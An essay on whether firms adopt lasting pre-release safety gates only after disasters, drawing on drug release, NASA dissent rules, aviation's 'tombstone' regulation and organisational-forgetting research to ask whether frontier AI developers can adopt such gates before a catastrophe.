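# Do firms adopt lasting safety reviews only after a disaster, and can AI developers adopt them before one?

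## Release reviews, disasters and how to tell whether a review lasted

A release gate is a review that a product must pass before launch or use, run by people with the power to stop it. Car makers, drug makers, space agencies and chemical companies all run such reviews. They set up many of the strictest ones after people had died, and many of those weakened within years. Whether a disaster has to come first now matters to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that industry leaders said publicly in September 2026 that AI was improving too fast and that no company could slow down alone. It adds that at most of these companies, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. If lasting gates come only after disasters, AI developers will get theirs only after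 a catastrophe, possibly an irreversible one.

### How a release gate works

In a release review, the team that made a product hands over evidence before it ships. Someone outside the team judges the evidence and either approves the release or refuses. A rule determines whether the firm's managers can release the product despite a refusal.

The evidence in a release review is mostly records. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the EU guideline on releasing batches of medicine, lists 21 things that must be in order before a batch can go on sale, including audit reports on the sites that made and tested the batch, a documented supply chain, test results that match the product's specification, and investigations of anything unexpected. *Production record review*, a rule in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires a drug maker's quality control unit to review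 and approve all production and control records. For a new offshore oil platform, the US offshore rules in the eCFR instead require the operator to confirm before start-up that the construction matches its specifications, that emergency procedures are in place, that the crew has finished its training and that the operator has acted on its own hazard analysis. An AI developer's nearest equivalent is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by test results, that a model is acceptably safe to deploy.

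The choice of reviewer varies more than the paperwork does. In the EU, the reviewer is a named individual, the Qualified Person, who must know the manufacturing steps in detail and who records each certificate in a register that inspectors can consult for at least five years. In the US, it is a department. The eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit* gives that unit "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, packaging and finished drugs. NASA splits the job among technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, and funds them from outside the project's budget. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) explains that engineers and safety staff have their own funding and line of appeal so that a project manager under schedule pressure controls neither. The separation is incomplete, because NASA's rules still require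 the project manager to agree to the appointment of the chief engineer who will check the project.

A review becomes a gate when a named person or body has stop authority, the recognised power to block a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish this sharply from weaker powers that people confuse with it, such as recommending a stop, requesting a delay or publishing concerns.

The strength of a safety review depends a good deal on whether work can proceed when nobody says anything. An uncertified batch of medicine stays at the factory or travels under quarantine, and the manufacturer needs safeguards, such as separate storage, to keep it out of saleable stock. The Qualified Person can therefore block a batch by not signing. Offshore drilling, by contrast, continues unless someone stops it. Any worker may halt work that creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant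 environmental harm, everyone told to stop must comply at once, and work resumes only when the person with ultimate authority on the platform determines that the danger is gone. That power is broad, but it depends on someone speaking up, which tired people on a late project often don't do.

NASA's procedures set out how a safety reviewer can be overruled. A technical authority must formally agree to decisions that leave a risk to safety or to the mission. If the authority and the project manager disagree, they write down the facts they agree on and the points they dispute, and the dispute goes up through successive levels of management, as far as NASA's Administrator if necessary. Managers may not punish the dissenter, but the project manager may "proceed at risk" before the dispute is settled, after telling the next level up. A NASA engineer's refusal therefore guarantees a written record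 and a senior manager's attention, but not that the work stops. The Qualified Person has a stronger veto, since only certified batches may be sold, but can still pass a batch with an unexpected manufacturing deviation if it meets its registered specifications and a risk assessment finds the effect negligible.

### Approvals and recalls

A release gate is easily confused with two other decisions, and medicine has all three. A regulator first grants a marketing authorisation, which is permission to sell a drug at all. At the release gate, the firm's own Qualified Person then decides whether each batch matches that authorisation. A recall happens after sale, when the harm may already have begun.

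A release review is internal if the firm makes the decision, even when the law requires the review, as EU and US law do for drug makers. Distinguishing internal reviews from regulators' decisions and recalls still matters when judging firms, because a regulator's refusal isn't evidence that anyone inside the company could have refused, and a company that recalls faulty products promptly may have had no working review before release. Internal reviews can also make recalls easier to investigate. One stated purpose of *Annex 16* is to let investigators quickly find the records and the people who signed when a firm has to recall a batch.

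Release is a less clear boundary for AI, because a model can act on the world while it is still inside the company that built it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers have become more open about external releases, but outsiders know far less about how they decide on internal deployment, where only the developer's own staff and systems use a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that both external and large-scale internal deployments must wait until the appropriate governance body finds the safety case adequate. That review happens after training, and the evaluators gave the developer 10% on a separate criterion, a commitment to pause development, because they found no clear promise to do so.

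### Four triggers

Something prompts a firm to set up a gate, and the possibilities sort into four:

- **The firm's own disaster.** A disaster here is an event that kills people or does comparable harm and that investigators publicly trace to a product or plant.
- **Another firm's disaster.**
- **A near miss**, an event that could have become a disaster but did little or no harm.
- **None of these.** A founder's caution, a customer's demand or a law that no particular accident inspired would all belong here.

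Catastrophes, near misses and other firms' accidents differ in how strongly they push a firm to change. *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a guide by ESReDA, a European association of safety specialists, reports that a catastrophe brings attention from managers and regulators, money for analysis, and pressure to change even rules that are normally hard to change. The attention is often short-lived. Near misses are far more common and so provide more data, but it is harder to win support for a costly change when nobody was hurt. Firms could learn from other firms' accidents without having one themselves, but people tell themselves that they operate differently, and the details needed to apply the lesson get lost between companies. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, for instance, had precursors at a Swiss plant in 1974 and at another American plant in 1977.

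Nearly every hazardous business has had a near miss, so a near miss should count as the trigger only if the people who set up the gate acted because of it. When a firm sets up a gate because a new law requires it, the trigger depends on why legislators passed the law. If they were responding to deaths at a competitor, the trigger is another firm's disaster, even if the firm that set up the gate had none of its own.

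### Measuring how long a gate lasts

Three measures together roughly show how durable a review is: the years until its first documented weakening, the years until the next comparable failure, and whether the authority to stop a release still exists.

The measure of years to first weakening is flawed because it counts only weakening that someone documented. Safety margins usually shrink in small steps, each of which becomes normal before anyone takes the next. ESReDA warns that people working inside such a system find this hard to see and that outside auditors have a better chance. Where no auditor looked, the first written account of the weakening may come from the inquiry into the next accident, which makes the measured interval too long, sometimes by decades.

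The time until the next comparable failure is easier to measure but harder to interpret, because disasters are rare even where safety is poor. If a certain kind of plant with no safety review would have a disaster about once in 50 years, the chance of 20 years without a disaster is e^(−20/50), or about 67%. A review that cuts the risk tenfold raises that chance to about 96%. Twenty years without a disaster are thus only about 1.4 times as likely with an excellent review as with none. A long period without a disaster is therefore weak evidence that a review works, and a single early failure can be bad luck.

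The last thing to check is the stop authority, which can remain on an organisation chart long after it has lapsed in practice. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a stop nobody has used or tested "is a claim, not a fact". They would measure how many decisions changed after a challenge rather than how many stops a firm made, since a good review changes decisions before anyone has to block them. NASA's case is hard to judge. Hyde and colleagues recount that, after investigators of a shuttle accident called for an independent engineering authority, NASA first planned for specially appointed warrant holders outside the projects' authority and funding, then later moved to the present arrangement of parallel engineering and safety chains. The independent funding survived the change, but whether the stop authority did depends on how much weight one gives to the manager's right to proceed at risk.

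The measures can also give conflicting results. A firm might take away its reviewers' veto after three years and then go 30 years without an accident. Its review would have failed early by the first and third measures but would look like a success by the second.

### Erosion and justified relaxation

Firms sometimes have good reasons to loosen a review. A review designed for a poorly understood chemical may be excessive once toxicologists have studied the chemical. Treating every change as decay would make the record look worse than it is, so "erosion" here means weakening a review, in practice or on paper, without evidence that the danger has fallen.

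British safety regulators have worked on this distinction for decades, because UK law obliges firms to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A firm must keep adding protections until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, now-withdrawn guidance for inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats relaxing controls as exceptional. Acceptable reasons include new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people had thought, or a significant fall in the number of people at risk. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025), from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), takes a similar position. Operators may depart from current good practice, but ONR may ask them for evidence that the alternative reduces risk equally well, and it does not usually accept less protection.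 It also does not consider whether a particular operator can afford a measure.

Both of HSE's examples concern the hazard itself. A tight budget, a missed deadline or a rival's launch gives a firm a motive to relax its release review but no information about how dangerous the product is.

Intentions are hard to establish years later, so a practical test has to rely on written records. ESReDA suggests checking for a recorded risk analysis behind a change, for example where a plant has cut its maintenance spending or runs above its design pressure. NASA similarly requires a team that wants a waiver from a requirement to submit its reasons and a risk evaluation, and the organisation that set the requirement normally decides. These practices suggest a workable rule that a relaxation is justified if evidence of lower danger existed before the change and someone who did not stand to gain from the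 change accepted that evidence. By this rule, a change that turns out to be harmless can still be erosion if the firm made it without such evidence.

The hardest cases are those in which the only new evidence is that nothing has gone wrong. Normalization of deviance is the gradual acceptance of a warning sign as normal because nothing bad has followed it yet. The people involved feel they are learning from experience, and sometimes they are. If a product's failures would be frequent, thousands of uses without one are real evidence of safety. But for rare disasters, the arithmetic above applies, and a few years without one justify very little confidence.

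### Why case histories cannot give a rate

Counting how many known gates followed a disaster would not give a reliable rate, because gates are more likely to become known after a disaster. Safety investigations, as ESReDA observes, classically begin with large and visible failures. A disaster leads to an inquiry with witnesses, documents and a published history of who overruled whom, while a gate that catches a bad product leaves only a form in the firm's files.

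The distortion can be large. Suppose there are 100 lasting gates, half created after a disaster and half without one. If historians can find good records for 40 of the post-disaster gates but only 5 of the others, 40 of the 45 known cases (89%) will have followed a disaster, although the true share is 50%. Gates that grew out of near misses are especially likely to be missing from the records, because staff under-report near misses and some companies' lawyers advise against keeping incident databases that could be used against the company in court.

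Relying on accident inquiries biases estimates of how often release reviews erode. It inflates them because inquiries examine reviews that failed, and deflates them because reviews that have eroded without an accident so far attract no inquiry. Nobody can work out the net effect from the inquiry reports alone. Some researchers partly fill this gap by studying normal operations, through audits and by watching how people catch small deviations before they grow. To measure the true rate, researchers would need something more like a medical cohort study, in which they listed every firm in an industry in a given year, before anyone knew the outcomes, and then followed those firms forward.

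Case histories can still settle narrower questions. One well-documented review that lasted and was adopted without a prior disaster is enough to refute the claim that a disaster must always come first. Inquiries can compel testimony, so they often show in detail how a review's power to stop a release failed, which counting cases cannot show.

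## The view that strict reviews come only after deaths

Political scientists who study disasters, critics of aviation regulators and many people who work on AI hold some version of this view. Most of them write about governments rather than firms. Their arguments are still relevant to release gates, partly because firms run many gates to comply with a law and because managers, much like regulators, must choose between a sure loss now and the risk of an accident that may never happen.

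### Focusing events

A focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event that makes the public and policymakers pay more attention to a problem. The political scientist Thomas Birkland did much to develop the idea in *After Disaster*, where he studied the political aftermath of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland and Schwaeble write in *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* (2019) that a disaster usually exposes a danger, leads people who want change to organise around it, and opens a "window of opportunity" for proposals that had little chance before.

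The reforms adopted after a crisis are often old proposals. Balleisen (2014) argues in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* that a crisis is more likely to bring significant change if the government had already invested in reforms that then stalled. Change is also more likely if the harm is severe, if there are clear villains and victims, and if people think the same thing could happen to them.

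Many historical cases support this view. Balleisen, a historian at Duke University, notes that mining accidents led to workplace safety rules, railway accidents to compulsory safety equipment, cholera epidemics to public health systems, London's "killer fogs" to pollution controls, and the chemical disasters at Seveso and Bhopal to process safety rules. Balleisen's examples also include drug approval laws.

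But a list of successes can't show how often reform needs a disaster. In *Recalibrating risk*, the closing chapter of their book on regulation after crises, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) quote earlier scholars who found the claim that reform needs a disaster so widely held that it "remains virtually unexamined". Their own book doesn't test it either. They wanted to know how regulatory change happens after a crisis, so they chose oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes that were typically followed by some change.

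### Tombstone regulation

In aviation, the phrase "tombstone agency" describes this pattern. Barry Popik's *Tombstone Agency*, a history of the phrase, quotes Mary Schiavo, then inspector general of the US Transportation Department, saying in 1996 that people called the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) the tombstone agency because it made safety changes only after "a major loss of life". The phrase dates back to at least 1977, when James B. King of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, asked whether that board had to be a tombstone agency.

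Much of the FAA's delay comes from how it must justify its rules, rather than from the negligence that critics seem to allege. It has to compare a rule's costs with its benefits. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the cost is often easy to calculate, and after a fatal crash the FAA can point to deaths that the rule would have prevented. Before a crash it has no such data. The requirement therefore creates what The Air Current calls a "structural bias" towards acting late.

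According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an industry-funded group, a regulator can count about $6.4 million in benefits for each life it expects a rule to save. In 2011 the FAA tightened its rules on pilots' working hours but left out cargo carriers. Officials said that including them would have cost up to $300 million over ten years, as Claims Journal (2012) reported. To cover $300 million from lives saved alone, the FAA would have had to predict that the rule would prevent about 47 deaths in that decade. That would mean preventing many crashes, because cargo planes carry few people.

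Bill Voss, the foundation's president, told Claims Journal that the excellent safety record of US airlines could be the biggest reason the FAA was unable to act early. The foundation noted that major US airlines had gone over a decade without an accident, and that the FAA had barely managed to justify even the rule it did pass.

### Warning shots in AI

People who work on AI use the term "warning shot" for an incident that alerts the world to a larger danger in time to respond. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that pauses, limits on deployment and mandatory oversight may be open to discussion only after an incident. Governments find it hard to justify acting on an abstract and unlikely risk. After an incident, advocates can ask them to respond to a failure that has happened instead of one that is forecast.

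Some prominent researchers now expect such an incident soon. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the Nobel prize-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as saying in an interview, "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl." Hinton meant an AI-powered attack on energy systems that takes down power grids or the financial system for a long time. He thought the world could recover from that, and that it might be enough to make leaders pay attention.

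According to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the head of one AI company did not expect governments to intervene until there was a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". The executive regarded that as the best case, because the alternative was a bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe later. Gardels relays this account in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, and Russell told NDTV much the same story at an AI summit in India. This is second-hand evidence of one unnamed person's beliefs, and little evidence of what governments would do.

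The belief may be partly self-fulfilling, because if companies wait for governments and governments wait for a disaster, neither will act before one happens. Russell says that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both want to stop but will do so only if everyone else agrees, which he sees as a signal to governments to step in.

### The firm's calculation

A firm can weigh costs against risks carefully and still decide against a strict safety review, so the case for this view doesn't depend on managers being callous or foolish.

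Suppose a gate costs a firm $50 million per release, including the sales it loses while the product waits. The firm believes a release without the gate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. A disaster would cost society $100 billion, but the firm can lose only its $20 billion in assets. For simplicity, suppose the gate would prevent every disaster.

The firm's expected loss from skipping the gate is $20 billion ÷ 1,000, or $20 million. That is less than $50 million, so the firm skips it. Society's expected loss is $100 million, twice what the gate costs. Then a disaster happens somewhere in the industry, and the firm raises its estimate of the risk to 1 in 200:

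| | Believed chance of disaster | Firm's expected loss | Society's expected loss | Cost of gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the disaster | 1 in 1,000 | $20 million | $100 million | $50 million |
| After the disaster | 1 in 200 | $100 million | $500 million | $50 million |

The gate now pays for itself twice over, although the product is exactly as dangerous as before.

After one disaster, a firm can rationally raise its estimate of the risk per release fivefold. Suppose it originally thought there was an 80% chance that products like its own could not cause a disaster at all, and a 20% chance that each release carried a 1 in 200 risk, for an overall estimate of 1 in 1,000. A single disaster rules out the first possibility, so the estimate rises to 1 in 200. Institutions sometimes keep believing that something is impossible for a long time. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t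 Sci-Fi* describes how the French Academy of Sciences denied in the late 18th century that stones could fall from the sky, and changed its position only when the evidence became undeniable.

With these numbers, the gate benefits society enough to justify its cost if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 2,000, but it benefits the firm enough only if the chance is above 1 in 400. If the chance is between those two figures, even a firm that estimates the risk accurately will skip a gate that would be worthwhile for society.

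Managers have even less reason to insist on a gate than the arithmetic implies. At every release, they see the $50 million in the budget and the missed launch date. The benefit is an accident that doesn't happen, so they can rarely prove that the gate prevented anything. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, a manager who skips the gate will look right 999 times out of 1,000.

In the example, a firm that causes $100 billion of damage with $20 billion of assets goes bankrupt, so only its competitors are left to learn from the disaster and adopt the gate. They might still not adopt it if it would catch only half of disasters, because it would then save a competitor an average of $50 million per release, the same amount it costs.

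### Other ways to change the calculation

In this calculation, the firm adopts the gate when the chance of disaster, multiplied by what the firm stands to lose, exceeds the cost of the gate. A disaster raises the firm's estimate of that chance. The firm would also adopt the gate before any disaster, with its original estimate of the risk, if the gate cost less than $20 million or if the firm stood to lose more than $50 billion. Laws, liability, outside evaluators and agreements between competitors can all change these terms.

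Even the firm's estimate can change without a disaster. A laboratory test or a near miss that ruled out the comforting possibility would raise it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, just as a disaster would. But managers who stand to lose money can dispute a test result much more easily than they can deny a wrecked plant.

Governments have occasionally responded to shocks that killed nobody. *Warning shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the example of Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Within a year Congress had passed a law putting billions into education, and by 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation had tripled. But Sputnik was a rival's success, and the United States responded by speeding up its own research. A similar shock in AI could easily make developers less willing to wait for a review.

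The Option Space, a newsletter, credits the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 with opening a policy window in which several countries set up AI safety institutes and European legislators amended the EU's AI Act. The launch did not lead to any binding international agreement.

Leaders might also act early out of self-preservation. A different essay with the same title, *Warning shots*, argues that politicians could wait for most past disasters to happen before acting because their own lives were not at risk, whereas advanced AI threatens them too. It mainly compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. The precedent is mixed, because governments that understood the danger early still built the weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how to give them up.

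The US Acid Rain Program of 1990 is a better counterexample to the strict version of the view. Balleisen and colleagues cite it as a significant regulatory change with no crisis before it. It shows that legislators can impose costs on an industry without waiting for a catastrophe. But the program limited pollution and did not require a safety review before a product's release, so it does not settle whether strict product reviews can come before deaths.

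### Disasters that brought little reform

Deaths are often not enough to produce reform. Balleisen and colleagues suggest that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have produced no significant regulatory change. The summary of their book, *Policy Shock*, describes responses that range from stricter standards to "cosmetically masking inaction". In an earlier presentation, Balleisen says that reform after a crisis often takes a decade or more, and asks whether even the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster brought only limited change.

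Aviation has sometimes been slow to act after a disaster too. A year after an airliner and a private plane collided over San Diego in 1978, the United States still had no collision-avoidance system, and Washington Monthly (1979) reported that the FAA expected one only by the mid-1980s. One obstacle was a dispute over where to put the system. Air traffic controllers wanted it on the ground with them.

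*Lessons of Disaster* (Birkland, 2006) provides the most detailed evidence, on American policy towards earthquakes, hurricanes and floods. In 1988 Congress created a programme to pay for mitigation, meaning work that reduces the damage from future disasters. From then until mid-1996, spending on it was less than 2% of spending on general disaster relief. Birkland cites a study that found four dollars of benefits for every dollar spent on mitigation, so poor returns are unlikely to explain the low spending. Politicians gain much more from delivering relief quickly than from preventing damage that voters will never see.

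Communities also had to suffer a disaster before they could get money from this programme. After floods in the Midwest in 1993, Congress increased the funding but kept that condition, although experts had lobbied for a programme that paid for prevention before disasters. Congress created one in 2000, but Birkland considers its funding too small to do much about moderate or large disasters. He concluded that, after half a century of federal disaster laws, officials had adopted the idea of mitigation and written it into law without changing their behaviour.

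Project Impact, a federal programme that began in 1997 to help communities prepare for disasters, shows how hard it is to defend prevention. When an earthquake struck near Olympia, Washington, in 2001, Seattle suffered relatively little damage, and supporters gave the programme some of the credit. The Bush administration ended it that year, calling it ineffective, and the programme was too new for its supporters to have firm evidence that it worked.

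These cases are consistent with the claim that strict reviews come only after deaths, because a disaster could be necessary for reform without being sufficient. But they undermine any plan that relies on a disaster to bring reform. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on Birkland's research show that witnesses in Congress talked mostly about relief when they testified about a specific earthquake, and talked most about the national programme for reducing earthquake hazards when they weren't discussing a particular one.

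Several writers on AI draw a similar lesson. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* proposes that a warning shot is useful only if it is likely to happen, comes early enough to allow a response, and makes a strong impression. It concludes that quite possibly no warning shot will bring an adequate response. *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* argues that people will see a disaster as a warning only if someone has already explained what it would mean.

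*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites Covid as a case where a possible laboratory accident did not lead governments to ban the riskiest virus research. Experts disagreed about whether such an accident had started the pandemic. The page also predicts that any AI disaster people survive will involve a fairly weak system, and that people may draw the wrong conclusion from it. For instance, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, developers could argue that they needed to build more powerful AI quickly to defend against the next one.

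## The view that reviews weaken again whatever started them

Some researchers who study how organisations learn think that what triggers a safety effort matters less than what happens to it afterwards. In their account, a firm becomes cautious after a serious failure, then slowly turns its attention back to costs, growth or new products until it fails again. If everyday pressures cause this swing, they should weaken a release gate whether the firm set it up before a disaster or after one.

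### Drug companies after a serious error

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, developed the idea from NASA's loss of two space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and then tested it on all the companies that introduced drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 1997 and 2004. Of these 146 companies, 48 (33%) had a serious error in that period, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*. A serious error could lead to a drug's withdrawal on safety grounds, the FDA's refusal to approve a new drug, or a new boxed warning on a drug's label.

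The researchers measured a firm's attention to innovation by its patent applications, and its attention to safety by its drug testing and scientific articles connected to new clinical trials. After a serious error, firms applied for significantly fewer patents and did more testing and publishing. The extra caution then faded, and firms turned to other activities that led to new errors.

UT Austin News gives no figure for how far or how fast the caution declined, so its account supports the claim that firms become less cautious again, but not any particular timetable. Eight years is also a short time to test a theory that began with two accidents 17 years apart.

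The measures are also indirect, because the number of trials a company runs is weak evidence of whether anyone inside it can block a release. A firm may run more trials after a refusal because the FDA wants more data, whatever its managers think about safety. It may file fewer patents because withdrawing a drug has cost it money. Counting FDA refusals alongside withdrawals is odd, since a refusal can mean that the regulator stopped a bad drug before anyone bought it.

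Polidoro told UT Austin News that not a single data point in the sample supported the idea that a firm can be equally good at two competing goals. Limited attention is one explanation, but a limited research budget would produce the same pattern. *Driven to Distraction*, a study of accident reports from US gas pipeline operators between 2002 and 2012, gives more direct evidence for limited attention. The operators gave disproportionate attention to failures caused by human error. Those failures then became less common, while failures from other causes increased.

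But every cautious period in the drug study began with an error, so the study can't show whether caution that began some other way fades at the same speed, or at all. The claim that it also fades rests on theories about why caution fades.

### The claim that companies forget in three years

Chemical engineers repeat a more precise claim, that almost everyone in a company forgets an accident within three years and that this is why it happens again (Larkin, 2019, *Corporate Memory of Accidents Lasts Only Three Years*).

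The figure comes from Barry Throness's master's thesis on ConocoPhillips Canada, an energy company. *How to Communicate Accidents*, a page from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, explains that Throness took real incidents from the company's safety database and asked employees what they remembered. After three years, the memories were almost completely gone. The few people who still remembered an incident had either been directly involved or been responsible for the corrective work. Employees forgot incidents even where the company had circulated long written accounts and redesigned its training.

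This is weak evidence for a general law. Throness studied one company, and AIChE doesn't give the number of employees or incidents. The abstract of Throness's own article, *Keeping the memory alive* (2014), mostly describes the design of a training curriculum. It calls memory loss "very widespread" but doesn't give the three-year figure.

The AIChE page should also be read with care because Larkin Communication, the firm that prepared it, recommends dramatic illustrations and claims that people remember them up to eight times longer than text. In the experiment the page cites, people sorted index cards a few hours after first seeing them, which measures how accurately people remember pictures but not how long they remember them.

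Staff memory is also a poor measure of whether a safeguard has lasted. McCavit, Grounds and O'Neal (2018), in *Never Again*, complain that companies too often focus on learning from an incident instead of on what to change so that it can't recur. A rule that two people must sign before a plant starts up still works even if neither of them knows which accident led to it. But the rule is easier to abolish once nobody can explain what it is for.

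### Why caution fades

UT Austin News lists several causes of forgetting: employee turnover, new executives, reorganisation, cultural changes, tension with investors, and complacency after a long period without serious errors.

Staff turnover is the most familiar explanation. Chemical Processing's *6 Process Safety Pearls of Wisdom* quotes the British safety expert Trevor Kletz: "Organizations have no memory. Only people have memory". Dowell, in *Why Are the New People Making the Same Mistakes*, notes that a company also loses people's knowledge when they are promoted, go on holiday or are given other duties.

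Turnover is too slow to explain Throness's result by itself. If 15% of the staff leave each year, 61% of those who were there for an accident remain after three years and 20% after ten. A company would have to replace more than half its workforce every year to lose 90% of them in three years. Most of the forgetting in three years must therefore happen among people who stay. Turnover matters much more over a decade, especially for a gate that depends on a handful of experienced reviewers.

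New leaders and investors directly affect whether a firm keeps its safety review. An executive who arrives five years after a disaster inherits the burden of the review without having dealt with the accident that justified it. Investors who accepted delays right after the disaster may be less patient once competitors are releasing products faster.

Quiet years make both problems worse because, as Palmquist reports, success tends to make organisations complacent. Liu and Triantis built a computer simulation of this process in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*. In their model, an error causes a sudden rise in attention to safety. Knowledge about safety builds up more slowly and makes further errors less likely. With fewer errors to renew it, attention declines at a rate proportional to the amount left. If the average erosion time were 24 months,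 half the extra attention would be gone after about 17. Knowledge then declines too, and errors become more likely again.

The simulation uses no new data, and it assumes that attention decays, so it isn't evidence that real firms forget. It does show how a safety effort's success can weaken that effort. In one version, the swings die down and the firm keeps slightly more knowledge than it started with, so the loss need not be total even in a model built around forgetting.

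### Normalization of deviance

Normalization of deviance, like forgetting, can weaken a review, even when people discuss every warning sign carefully. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this process in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a study of how NASA came to launch the shuttle despite years of damage to seals in its booster rockets.

Suppose engineers design a seal that should never leak. When it leaks slightly, they investigate, conclude that a backup seal would have held, and approve the next use. After several more small leaks, they regard small leaks as normal. When a larger one appears, they compare it with the leaks they have accepted instead of with the original design, so the increase looks modest. They have an analysis to support each decision, but together the decisions remove the requirement that the seal never leak.

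*How can individuals, groups and organizations learn from failure?* (Stockholm School of Economics, 2020) describes a review by Kristina Dahlin and colleagues, who call it a "spurious success" when a faulty process still ends well. The uses in between are spurious successes, and the engineers in the example treat each one as a test that the seal has passed.

Vaughan argued that the people at NASA were mostly following the agency's rules, not knowingly risking lives. If so, replacing reckless managers with conscientious ones won't keep reviews from weakening. A safety review can keep its meetings, its paperwork and its authority to stop work while the standard for using that authority gradually disappears.

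### Drift towards the safety boundary

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) gave a more general explanation in *Risk management in a dynamic society*. He pictured work as movement within a space that has three boundaries. The firm goes bankrupt beyond the first, the workload becomes intolerable beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third.

Rasmussen compared the small, constant variations in how people work to the random motion of gas molecules. These variations don't cancel out, because managers push for lower costs and workers look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move the organisation away from the boundaries of economic failure and unacceptable workload and so, very likely, towards the safety boundary. The firm notices rising costs and tired staff quickly, but it may not discover the safety boundary until it has crossed it.

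Backup protections can hide this movement. Suppose a plant has three independent safeguards, each of which fails once in 100 times when needed, so all three fail together once in a million times. If staff stop maintaining one safeguard, the risk rises a hundredfold to 1 in 10,000, but the plant still has about a 90% chance of getting through the next 1,000 emergencies without an accident. Rasmussen concluded that layered defences are likely to degenerate systematically wherever pressure to cut costs dominates, because breaching one has no visible effect.

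The weakening can also come from so many people's decisions that nobody sees all of it. Rasmussen's diagram of the 1987 Zeebrugge ferry disaster includes extra equipment from the shipyard, excess loads from truck companies, excess passengers, time pressure from managers and a change in docking procedure. People in different departments made these decisions at different times, each trying to do their own job cheaply. Rasmussen thought preventing the final mistake in such a case would only have delayed the accident until something else set it off.

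This theory offers the best reason to expect reviews to weaken regardless of what started them, because the pressures it describes don't depend on the trigger. The evidence for it is weaker. Rasmussen cites court reports on the Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl disasters, which leave out firms that faced the same pressures and stayed safe. The theory also doesn't predict how long a particular firm will take to reach the boundary of safe operation.

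Rasmussen also thought that safety campaigns could counter drift, but only for as long as they continue. According to UT Austin News, the media, lobby groups and government agencies can supply some of that pressure from outside, particularly after a catastrophe. So whether a gate lasts may depend on whether somebody keeps applying pressure after the public has lost interest.

A review can even weaken without anyone relaxing it. Rasmussen observed that technology changes faster than management structures, and that laws change more slowly still. US regulators typically needed six to ten years to write adequate detailed rules. A review that still tests for an older product's hazards may look as strict as before but miss the dangers of the new product.

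### How a clean record can mislead a firm

A firm can persuade itself to drop a gate even if it forgets nothing. In the previous section's example, a disaster elsewhere in the industry had raised the firm's estimate of the chance of disaster to 1 in 200. The $50 million gate is worth its cost as long as that estimate stays above 1 in 400.

Suppose it holds this belief about as firmly as if it had seen one failure in 200 releases. After *n* more releases without a disaster, it has one failure in 200 + *n*, and its estimate falls to 1/(200 + *n*):

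| Clean releases since the disaster | Firm's estimate of the risk | Firm's expected loss without the gate | Society's expected loss without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 200 | $100 million | $500 million |
| 100 | 1 in 300 | $67 million | $333 million |
| 200 | 1 in 400 | $50 million | $250 million |
| 1,800 | 1 in 2,000 | $10 million | $50 million |

After 200 clean releases, the gate costs the firm as much as it saves, and after one more the firm would rather drop it. A company with ten releases a year reaches 200 in 20 years, and one with weekly releases reaches it in under four. The gate would last longer if the firm held its estimate more firmly. If that estimate carried as much weight as a record of ten failures in 2,000 releases, it would take 2,000 clean releases for the gate to cost as much as it saves.

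The calculation is seriously flawed because the releases may have been clean because of the gate. The example assumed that the gate prevents every disaster, so the firm would have had 200 clean releases whether the risk without the gate was 1 in 200 or 1 in 20. Its record therefore provides no information about that risk, and its estimate should still be 1 in 200.

With a less effective gate, the firm still learns, but slowly. If the gate stops 90% of disasters, the firm learns only about a tenth as much from each clean release as it would without the gate. The firm would then need about 2,000 clean releases, rather than 200, to justify halving the estimate.

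### When relaxing a review makes sense

Some of the decline in caution is probably sensible, because a firm may need to pay less attention to the problems a disaster revealed once it has fixed them. Liu and Triantis, citing the drug company study, say attention falls over time partly because firms have resolved many of their problems or learned to manage them better. Patents and trial counts don't show whether a company has solved a problem or stopped looking for it.

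Caution can also harm the public, as when a drug company fails to sell a safe medicine. Polidoro said that neither safety nor the goals that compete with it are necessarily better, and that firms have to compromise. But Polidoro also insisted that a period without serious errors doesn't justify a weaker focus on safety.

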